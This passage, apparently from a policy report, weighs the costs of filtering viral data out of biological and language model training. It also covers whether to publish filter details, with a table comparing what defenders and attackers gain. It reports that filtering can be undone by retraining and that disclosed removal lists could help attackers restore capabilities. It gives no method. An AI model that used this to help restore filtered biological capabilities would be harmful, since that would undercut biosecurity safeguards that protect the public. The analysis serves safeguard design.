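The same weakness can be useful when a model runs on the developer's own server. The developer could run one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library only for approved users. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, because users can connect it to whatever they like.

### Beneficial research loses a tool

Filtering can also make a model less useful to defenders. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that EvolutionaryScale had left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM3. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at predicting viral fitness, which he said "reduces the scientific value of the tool" for people who study viruses or develop vaccines. The loss extends beyond infectious disease. The New York Times (2026) notes that doctors treat some genetic disorders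 by loading genes into viruses, which carry them into the patient's cells.

The results on general ability don't refute this objection, because a filtered model may work as well as ever for 99 scientists out of 100 and be almost useless to the one who works on vaccines. In the illustrative model, that scientist's work may be a large part of the safety value.

A narrower filter would preserve more of the model's legitimate uses. For models with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broad filter discarded 42 times as many entries but did only about 60% more damage to the model's predictions of viral proteins. The damage from narrower filters stayed largely within the virus families they covered, so a researcher who studies plant viruses could keep most of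 the capabilities she needs. The extra damage from a broad filter grew with model size, however, so the trade-off may favor a narrow filter less in larger models.

Developers of language models can also filter individual words or pieces of words out of the training data, rather than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off between removing dangerous capabilities and keeping useful ones. It still calls filtering a "blunt instrument", because the filter selects text related to a dangerous subject, much of which may not make a model more dangerous.

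The most complete reply is to give approved researchers the full model through managed access. Removable modules make this cheaper. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the dangerous and useful parts of a subject may overlap too much for any method to separate them. In that case, researchers need the same module that the developer is trying to keep from attackers.

Removing a model's dangerous capabilities provides less protection, and takes less away from researchers, if an equally good unfiltered model is already public. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of biological AI models other than language models have any safeguards.

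### Whether to publish the filter

A developer that releases a filtered model also has to decide how much to say about the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they judged the result. Without those details, other developers can't copy effective filters or avoid repeating mistakes.

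The danger is that a list of everything the filter removed is also a list of what an attacker needs to restore the capability. The discarded documents themselves would be even more convenient. A review body can consider the parts separately:

| Part | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and share of data removed | Knowledge of what the model can't do | Almost nothing | Publish |
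| Filtering method | A safeguard to copy and improve | A way to sort public data | Usually publish |
| Examples the filter missed | A chance to fix it | A guide to what the model still knows | Share with other developers |
| Full list or discarded documents | A check for mistakes; the means to remove the same items | Ready-made material for retraining | Managed access, if the material is hard to collect |

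O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents their filter removed. They described this as a precaution, since the material was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The redaction may be weaker than it looks, because someone with the filtering code and the same public web text could run the filter again and keep what it rejects.

A developer can also reveal the list by publishing the filtered dataset, since anyone with the original collection can compare the two. Epoch AI found that developers shared the training data for 46% of the biological models it reviewed. Secrecy would have been pointless for Evo 2, because the filtering rule fits in one sentence and anyone with a public database of genomes can apply it. Researchers also need to know the rule so that they don't trust the model's predictions about the excluded viruses.

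Maiwald and colleagues had a harder decision because their main finding was that the safeguard can be undone with few resources. They called this a possible information hazard but published it to show that open-weight models need other protections. They withheld the weights, the filtered and removed data, and the retraining code. Yet they state that the paper and its appendix contain all the information needed to reproduce the results, including the training settings, and the sequences come from public sources. A competent reader could therefore repeat the work, so this is close to full publication, and the redaction mainly hinders people who can't write the code themselves.

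The team's preferred protections include controls on the data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data the way institutions already handle sensitive health records. Such controls would make a filter harder to undo, but only for data that isn't already online.
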